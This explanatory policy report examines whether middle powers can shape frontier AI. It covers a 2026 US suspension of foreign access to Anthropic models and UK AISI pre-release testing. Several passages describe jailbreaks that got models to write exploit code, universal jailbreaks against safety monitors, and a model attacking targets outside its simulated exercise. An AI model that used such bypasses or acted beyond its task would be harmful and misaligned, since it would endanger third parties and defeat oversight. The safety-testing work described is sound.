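# Whether middle powers can shape frontier AI or must mainly adopt what others build

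## What middle powers are, who builds frontier AI and what influence would mean

A middle power is a state with substantial economic, diplomatic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China. A few American companies build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, Chinese developers follow some months behind, and almost every other country uses what those two groups sell or give away. Whether middle powers can influence these developers or are mainly their customers matters a good deal to a country like Australia, which has minerals, land and a close alliance with the United States but no company close to building frontier models.

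"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. A frontier developer is a company that trains these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### Which states count

There is no official list of middle powers, as Evans (2025) acknowledges in *Australia's middle power diplomacy matters*. Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, describes them as states that are too weak to impose their preferences on others but have enough diplomatic skill, credibility and motivation to achieve things that small states cannot, usually by building coalitions. Population is a poor guide, since Norway and Indonesia both count as middle powers.

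Scholars have defined middle powers by their size, by their good multilateral behaviour, or by whether they claim the title. In *Is Australia a middle power?*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Andrew Carr finds all three approaches inadequate and proposes a definition based on what a state can do. Under this definition, a middle power can defend itself, has little capacity to coerce others, and can reshape parts of the international system to suit its interests. Carr thinks Australia meets this definition, but later became less sure of the concept itself. In *Is anyone a middle power?*, Robertson and Carr (2023) treat it as losing its application to the real world.

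Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, which helps. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, apply it to places that host no frontier developer but carry weight in how governments and firms deploy, buy and regulate models. Australia, Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea are all in their sample. To decide who hosts a frontier developer they borrow a line from Californian law, 10^26 computing operations in training. Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral both train general-purpose models and both fall below it. (The line is a rough stand-in for capability, since better methods get more out of the same number of operations.)

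Some of the five are harder to classify than others. Britain is home to DeepMind, but Google has owned the company since 2014. Evans ranks Japan above the middle powers, among the "major powers", though in AI it relies on American chips, cloud services and frontier models much as the other four do. South Korea has the strongest industrial position of the five, for reasons discussed below.

The European Union is a borderline case because it is a bloc of states with a great power's market but a middle power's AI industry. Its market is large enough that developers want to stay in it, and its AI Act places legal duties directly on the makers of general-purpose models. It has developers of its own, most notably Mistral, but none at the frontier, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) states that the EU will not become a leader there.

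### How a frontier model comes about

Building frontier AI starts with chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Chatham House notes that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory that the chips use. Steps like these are chokepoints because few suppliers can perform them and others cannot soon replace those suppliers.

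The chips then go into data centres. "Compute" is the usual shorthand for the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, although this count ignores differences in size.

Data centres need a lot of electricity. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about what New York state draws at its peak. A new site in Virginia can wait four to seven years for a grid connection, according to *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report on Australia's access to frontier AI. Utilities, planning authorities and local voters control this step, and every country has them.

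Researchers are the most mobile input. More of them work in the United States than anywhere else, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and Switzerland and Singapore have more per head. Capital is much less evenly spread. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, MeriTalk reported from the Stanford index, and The Next Web (2026) puts it at 23 times China's. Both figures leave out state money, so the gap with China is smaller than they suggest.

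Training turns all this into a model. In the first phase, pre-training, the model predicts missing or upcoming pieces of a vast body of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) after each error. Leading runs have covered tens of trillions of word fragments and lasted more than 100 days. The second phase, post-training, uses worked examples and rewards to make the model more useful and better behaved. The developer controls nearly all of this process, including the data, safety work, tests and release date.

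Inference means running a finished model. Every answer has to be computed on a chip, so even a country that never trains a model needs compute. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and can cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded, but it might not publish the weights of the next version.

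How much a country gives up by using open models depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined index of capability. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

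### The American and Chinese shares

| What is counted | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | 2025 |
| AI compute, by the country where chips ended up (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | 2022 to October 2026 |
| AI compute, by owner (Epoch AI) | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | end of 2025 |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. South Korea released five notable models in 2025, and Canada, France and Britain one each. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since a model can qualify through citations or historical interest, so these counts make the countries lower down look closer to the frontier than they are. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes virtually all of the top-ranked models to American and Chinese companies.

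The two compute figures for China differ because they measure different things. The 10% comes from customs records and estimates of domestic production. The 5% counts chips that Chinese companies own but, according to Epoch AI, leaves out smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of China's total compute by Epoch's median estimate. CNAS gives a higher combined figure for the two countries, 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

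The customs-based figures leave about 18% of AI compute for the rest of the world, and American companies own part of that too. A data centre outside Sydney, for example, may be on Australian land and subject to Australian planning law but run on chips and cloud software that an American company controls. Epoch AI estimates on its *AI chips* page that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a country has to increase its purchases at that rate to keep its present share.

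### Four levels of influence

In *Why Was Australia Never a Middle Power?*, Shuhrat Baratov of the University of Canberra complains that people debating Australia's standing usually ask first whether it is a middle power and only later, if ever, what it wants. The paper borrows two questions from the political scientist David Baldwin: influence with respect to what, and influence over whom? For frontier AI, the first question has at least four answers. The examples are invented.

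1. A state can influence its own access to models. Say a government obtains a written promise that its hospitals will get each new medical model on the same day as American hospitals.
2. It can influence how developers sell models on its territory and how the models behave there. A regulator might require chatbots to refuse betting tips to anyone under 18, and the developer adds a filter for accounts in that country.
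3. It can influence how a developer builds, tests and secures its models everywhere. Government testers find that an unreleased model gives usable help with making a nerve agent, and the developer retrains it before anyone in the world can use it.
4. It can influence what developers build and how fast. Several states agree to withhold a component until developers accept a limit on the next generation of models, and the largest training run of the year starts eight months late.

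Much of the disagreement about middle powers comes from confusing these levels. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI strategy, argues that middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier development through domestic law were always marginal and are now counterproductive, and that the practical work lies in governing deployment. That is a pessimistic view of levels 3 and 4. It is compatible with his more optimistic view of the other levels. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht describes middle powers as leaving options in AI strategy unused, because countries without frontier systems do much to determine how AI affects people's lives.

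A change at one level can also spread to another. A local rule (level 2) changes a developer's conduct everywhere (level 3) if maintaining two versions costs more than applying the stricter one to all customers. If the developer can comply by adding a filter or an extra document, the change stays local. Success at one level may also bring nothing at another. For example, a country could have excellent access to every new model but no influence over how any of them is made.

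### What a state can bargain with

A state has leverage when it can grant, withhold or attach conditions to something that a developer or its government wants or fears losing. The most familiar kind is market access, which a state can control by law when it fines a company, sets terms of sale or keeps a product out. How much these measures hurt the company depends on how many paying customers live in that country.

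Skill in testing AI systems is a different source of influence, because the developer benefits from it. A government team with access to classified knowledge about weapons may find dangers that a company's own staff cannot recognise. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that because advanced AI systems are opaque, authority shifts towards whoever runs the audits and certification schemes. It adds that when the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims, a technically capable third country can gain influence as a go-between.

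Some states supply scarce physical inputs such as lithography machines, memory chips or processed minerals. Others have land and energy, which Chatham House thinks may offer middle powers their highest potential leverage, since electricity could plausibly be the main bottleneck by 2030. The Gulf states also have capital. States can also pool markets, money or technical staff so that a developer cannot play one off against another. Liu (2026), of Cambridge's Bennett School, sees trusted partnerships between countries with complementary strengths as a better route to influence than pursuing independence.

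Having a useful resource is not the same as having leverage. Merchant sets out three tests for a supply asset, and adds a fourth for states that are not close American allies:

- Is it critical, so that other parts of the supply chain stop working without it?
- Is it hard to substitute, so that engineers cannot design the need away?
- Is it scarce, with few other sources now and little prospect of new ones?
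- Can the owner credibly withhold it?

A country that made every pump for cooling AI servers would control a critical part, because servers overheat without the pumps. But it would fail the second test if engineers could switch to a cooling system that needs no pump, and the third if a rival could open a pump factory within a year. If its own economy would collapse without pump exports, nobody would believe a threat to stop those exports.

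Merchant rejects the fourth test for Australia. Merchant argues that Australian assets are valuable to Washington because they come from a trusted ally, so threatening to withhold them would destroy their value. Australia should instead rely on "cooperative leverage", becoming so useful that the United States has its own reasons to keep it well supplied. Merchant's precedent is the AUKUS pact, through which Australia received advanced American defence technology without threatening anyone. But goodwill is hard to measure until the two governments want different things. A country that will never withhold an asset may still earn favours with it, but the other side decides how large they are.

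### Two opposed answers

One view is that middle powers should concentrate on buying and adopting AI well, because building at the frontier is out of their reach. Merchant cites an estimate of around US$500 billion for frontier development and points out that Mistral and Cohere are falling further behind despite heavy national backing. A second-rate national model is a poor investment whether or not foreign models remain available, because importing is cheaper if they do and the national model is too weak to replace them if they don't. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) similarly judge that a smaller state can control inference, data and deployment but cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

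Nor, on this account, can middle powers push the developers around. The companies answer to Washington, which in June 2026 suspended foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. When chips are short, a developer can serve its largest markets first and leave an awkward small one waiting. The gains from a technology go largely to those who use it widely, so every year that a government spends on symbolic rules or a lagging national champion is a year of lost productivity and weaker defences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that for countries behind the frontier, rapid adoption can outweigh the pursuit of sovereignty. (Merchant accepts most of these premises but wants Australia to bargain hard over the terms of its dependence.)

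The other answer is that middle powers hold more leverage than they use. An article for the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, argues that AI progress has come from scaling, which needs minerals, chips, buildings and power, and that any of these could become a bottleneck. Many of these possible bottlenecks lie outside the United States and China. American developers cannot train their next models without Taiwanese chip fabrication, Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory, and they are running short of sites where they can connect data centres to power. Chatham House holds that full self-sufficiency is impossible even for the two superpowers. The developers also need foreign revenue. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and revenue from American customers alone may not cover it.

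On this view, middle powers' limited influence so far is only weak evidence that they lack leverage, because their governments have mostly negotiated one at a time and asked for little. They have often given away sites, minerals and market access without conditions. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concedes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but argues that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. The Lowy article even proposes a global treaty to share the windfalls of AI, and urges Australia to act while the chokepoints, minerals and rule-making forums are still within its reach.

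## June 2026: the United States suspends foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models within hours, then lifted the ban 18 days later. This can be read as proof that allies have no say over their access to frontier AI (level 1), or as a sign that the United States cannot sustain a ban on their access to such a product.

### A model for selected partners

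In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Because this ability is as useful to attackers as to the people who maintain a bank's systems, Anthropic kept the model off general sale. It gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own code first. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the 12 main partners were mostly American technology companies and banks. The US government and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, also had access.

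Under this tiered access, a few vetted users get the strongest version, and everyone else gets a more guarded one or nothing. Other governments had to ask for a place in the upper tier. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to get one. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those countries. Anthropic had worked on the expansion with the US government for several weeks, so access to the upper tier was never Anthropic's decision alone.

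Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on one company.

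### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

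Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

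Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An Indian engineer in Texas on a work visa can have the same employer, billing address and internet connection as an American colleague. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Glasswing organisations also kept the older Mythos Preview.

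Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He did not explain why that risk called for a worldwide ban. Officials separately told Anthropic about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

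The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can repeat the test, whereas the government published no evidence for its view.

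Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* records speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out. The alleged motive is a dispute from earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly celebrated the June ban, though that does not show why Lutnick acted. The government soon asked OpenAI to restrict a model as well, but this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received, so the suspicion is hard to dismiss.

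### How using a model came to count as an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, uses these to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letters are confidential, take effect at once and require no public consultation. The bureau has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain customers in China.

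Treating a conversation with a chatbot as an export takes three steps:

1. American export law covers "technology" as well as goods. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A company that shows restricted blueprints to a Canadian engineer in Seattle has, in law, exported them to Canada.
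3. Letting someone use a model remotely counts as releasing its technology.

The third step was new. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

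The government would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If access lets a rival copy the technology this way, it might count as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules on deemed exports exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

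The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers a narrower theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), under which some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, might themselves be controlled technology. That would support a ban on those outputs, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which was the point in dispute.

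The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited was also an odd choice, because it concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia, while the letter applied equally to a hospital in Melbourne. On 18 June four members of the House asked Lutnick for the legal basis of the ban and the criteria for ending it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the ban. But Anthropic had complied within hours and a lawsuit takes months, so even a very good legal argument would have been little use to an ally that needed the model that week.

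### Access returns in stages

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, and they dealt with officials almost every day afterwards. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The list of approved organisations covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

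That same week, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, and its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, says that it limited the preview at the government's request and expected a general release within weeks. A later Carnegie Endowment paper, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026), says the government "barred" the release. That is too strong, because there was no public order, licence requirement or threat of penalties. But refusing would have been a considerable risk for OpenAI, since the same government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

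Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the ban. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to major new models, along with staff and computing power to help them.

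Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Developers in Toronto or Seoul regained access to a slightly more restrictive product, on terms that only Anthropic and the US government had negotiated. The US government had taken just over two weeks to reach level 3 (changing a model's safeguards everywhere) on the scale of influence set out earlier.

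Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly for foreigners. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over access for its international Glasswing partners, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the same situation in July.

### What allies and companies did

Allied governments mostly made speeches and asked for better treatment. The European Commission argued that American controls should not discriminate against trusted partners. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier challenged reporters to name a more trusted partner than Europe. The timing was awkward for Brussels, which was preparing to join Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals.

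The allies' best opportunity was a G7 lunch in Evian on 17 June, attended by Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told them that safe access to the best models was in both sides' interest. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz asked for close coordination with Washington. French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on supplying advanced models through "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

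Other politicians concluded that they should rely less on the United States. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Others wanted faster support for Mistral. The Commission's large technology sovereignty package came out on 3 June, before the ban, so it was not a response. No government is publicly known to have withheld, or threatened to withhold, a component, a site or a contract in return.

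On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* gives a later count of more than 100 American and allied signatories.

No public evidence connects the reversal or Anthropic's terms to an allied request. Lutnick's explanations in both letters concern Anthropic's safeguards and its promises to the US government. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American, which is further evidence against allied influence. Semafor reports that US officials were worried about foreign partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, so allies drew some unwelcome attention. The complaints in Evian may still have made officials hurry, since Trump heard them in person and Fable 5 returned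 to every country at once. But the administration would have done the same if it had wanted to calm the US software industry.

### Dependence, or the price of a cut-off

Winter-Levy saw the episode as a stark reminder that much of the world depends on the whims of the US government for frontier AI. That is hard to dispute on access, since allies had no warning, no vote and no appeal. Good relations with the US did not protect them either. Less than two weeks earlier, organisations in more than 15 partner countries had been promised access to Mythos. On 3 June Chatham House had warned that aligning with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

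The harm from the suspension is easy to exaggerate. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so no hospital could have built much around it, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working. A ban on a model that a health service had used for two years would be a much harsher test, but that has not happened yet.

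The other reading starts from how quickly Washington backed down. Rozenshtein predicted on 15 June that both sides would want a fast settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might increase American leverage at first but later encourage allies to go elsewhere. Those allies could turn to Chinese models, which can do most of what Fable 5 does, according to reports cited by the German Marshall Fund.

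The measurable commercial damage was small, though. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban barely changed its central estimate of the company's value, about $1.1 trillion. The ban mainly raised the chance of a very bad outcome, and most of that risk disappeared when Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its share sale on 18 November. The ban lasted only 18 days, so its effects don't show what a six-month ban would have cost.

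The bigger problem with this reading is that the ban also hit Americans. American companies lost their newest tools, American security experts protested, and an American developer's revenue was at stake. Washington therefore had many domestic reasons to retreat, but it might have had far fewer if Anthropic could have sorted its customers by nationality. Developers may gain that ability. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, already suggested in June that companies map which of their users were foreign nationals. Once developers can do this reliably, a government could cut off foreigners without affecting American users.

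Something like this happened with Mythos 5, when approved American institutions regained access while foreign partners waited. The dependence reading therefore fits the most powerful restricted models better, since they have few foreign customers and obvious military uses. Allies probably do have some protection when it comes to mass-market products, because a ban would cost developers foreign revenue they need. Governments don't have to negotiate for that protection, since it comes from having many paying customers.

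### Local data centres and copies of the weights

Hosting Anthropic's models on its own soil would not have protected a country from the suspension. If Anthropic had served Fable 5 to Australian users from a data centre outside Sydney, the letter would still have applied, because it covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Anthropic would still have controlled the software and faced criminal and civil penalties in the United States for leaving it on, so it would have shut down the Sydney service along with the others.

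Australia would have kept the building, the power connection and, if it owned them, the chips. Operators could then have moved the work to an open-weight model the same evening, without waiting for computing power abroad. Anthropic's tests suggest the replacement would have been good enough for routine security work, such as the tasks in the Amazon report. It would not have matched Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting difficult flaws.

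A usable copy of the weights would have protected more. With its own chips, engineers and any decryption keys it needed, a government could have kept running the model whatever Anthropic did. But it would not have received the new classifier, later repairs or the next model. Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, a frozen copy would lose most of its advantage over them within a year.

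Getting the copy of the weights would be the hard part. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls, since they are the technology itself. Washington could refuse a licence before the weights left the country, or allow the transfer only if an American company kept the keys. The developer would also be giving a foreign government its most valuable asset, which thieves could then steal from two places. So a state is most likely to get weights for a model that neither the developer nor Washington is very worried about losing.

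### The rules since June

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government measures on technology, lists the June directive as revoked on 30 June and lists no replacement. The revocation did not settle whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department could publish a general control with technical thresholds. Developers and foreign customers would then at least know in advance which models the department might restrict.

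The executive order's voluntary scheme, due in August, covers the US government's access to new models before release and the choice of early partners. It does not cover ordinary foreign customers. The order also states that it creates no legally enforceable rights for anyone. The three conditions that Anthropic accepted on 30 June included no promise to allies, such as notice before another suspension.

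## The UK AI Security Institute: influence through testing models before release

When Washington cut off foreign access in June, most allies could only ask for better treatment. Britain already worked closely with the developers through UK AISI, which tests new models before their public release. Developers have changed their safeguards because of its findings, which is influence at level 3 (how companies build, test and secure models everywhere). But developers give this access voluntarily, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of them to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had tested them.

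### A testing team inside government

The British government set up the institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of Britain's public supercomputers. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Testing is one of the few kinds of frontier work that a middle power can afford, as the institute's annual funding is still less than a thousandth of Merchant's figure for frontier development.

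The institute hired people from the companies it tests and from British intelligence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its former director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Few governments have AI researchers and security experts on the same team.

No British law requires a developer to hand over a model. The government relies instead on memoranda of understanding, which state each side's intentions but are not normally enforceable in court. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, notes that Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Canada's Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. In December 2025, Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum covering shared data, joint publications and studies of how to monitor a model's written reasoning. By then the institute had tested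 more than 30 models.

### What happens in a test

A test starts with access. An ordinary customer gets a finished product with all its protections switched on, which is not enough for a thorough examination. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company supplied for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse:

- versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed
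- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous requests

OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine the others one at a time. It disabled account bans too, because the testers' behaviour would otherwise have triggered them.

The testers then measure what the model can do. To test hacking, they use a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute has since built a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company network whose design has passed a security review, and the testers did not deliberately add a way in. Constantin (2026) reports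 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's model broke into it in all 12 runs.

The safeguards were off in those runs, so the result shows what an attacker could get the model to do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model, not what a member of the public could. The institute therefore tests the safeguards separately. Its staff look mainly for "universal" jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many different harmful requests, because one of these does far more damage than a technique that works once.

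The institute also checks whether a model does things that nobody asked for. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it gave the model hacking exercises in which another AI system simulated the whole environment. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute had good reason to simulate everything, because AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests earlier in the year.

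The institute shares its test results with the developer and parts of the British government, and publishes a selection. Until December 2025, it shared its findings mainly with officials and the companies. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, the institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and leaves commercially sensitive or national security material out of what it publishes. The institute does not certify models as safe or unsafe.

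The developer then decides whether to fix the problem, dispute the finding or release the model anyway. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the model's conduct in the simulations, with classifiers designed to block such activity. Because the institute and the developer can both keep findings private, outsiders mostly hear about problems that a company has fixed and is willing to discuss. The published cases therefore probably overstate the institute's influence.

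### Findings that changed a product

The best-documented case ran from May to August 2025, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. British testers attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI describes several changes that followed.

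The testers found universal jailbreaks that got past the AI monitors. OpenAI used these attacks to improve the monitors and measure whether the improvements worked, and gave some of its classifiers extra training. The testers also found that, because of how OpenAI had connected the parts of the product, harmful material could enter or leave through certain routes without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product's configuration to close them. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and set off so many warnings along the way that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

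These changes almost certainly reached users worldwide, including those whose governments had done nothing to secure them. OpenAI changed the safeguards in its main products and mentions no separate British version.

It's harder to say how much of the improvement came from Britain. OpenAI's testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns and involved several other outside groups, which might have found some of the same faults. The account also comes from OpenAI, which benefits from looking careful. But the company describes specific faults and repairs, which is much better evidence than general thanks.

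There is less evidence about Anthropic. Beaumont reports that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, but does not say how many were in each company's systems. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says that both companies made concrete security improvements after work by CAISI and the UK institute. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told parliament that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan did not give the number or say how serious the vulnerabilities were.

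All of these changes concern safeguards. There is no public case of a British finding leading a developer to cancel a model or train a smaller one, so the record does not show influence at level 4, which covers what developers build and how fast. This is partly because developers have already paid for most of a model's training by the time the testers receive it.

### September 2026: American testers first

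On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to UK AISI first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist to stay in line with the Trump administration. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic publicly and pointed out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

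Anthropic did not explain its decision, but a likely reason emerged on 24 September. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered three more models the companies had launched that week, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

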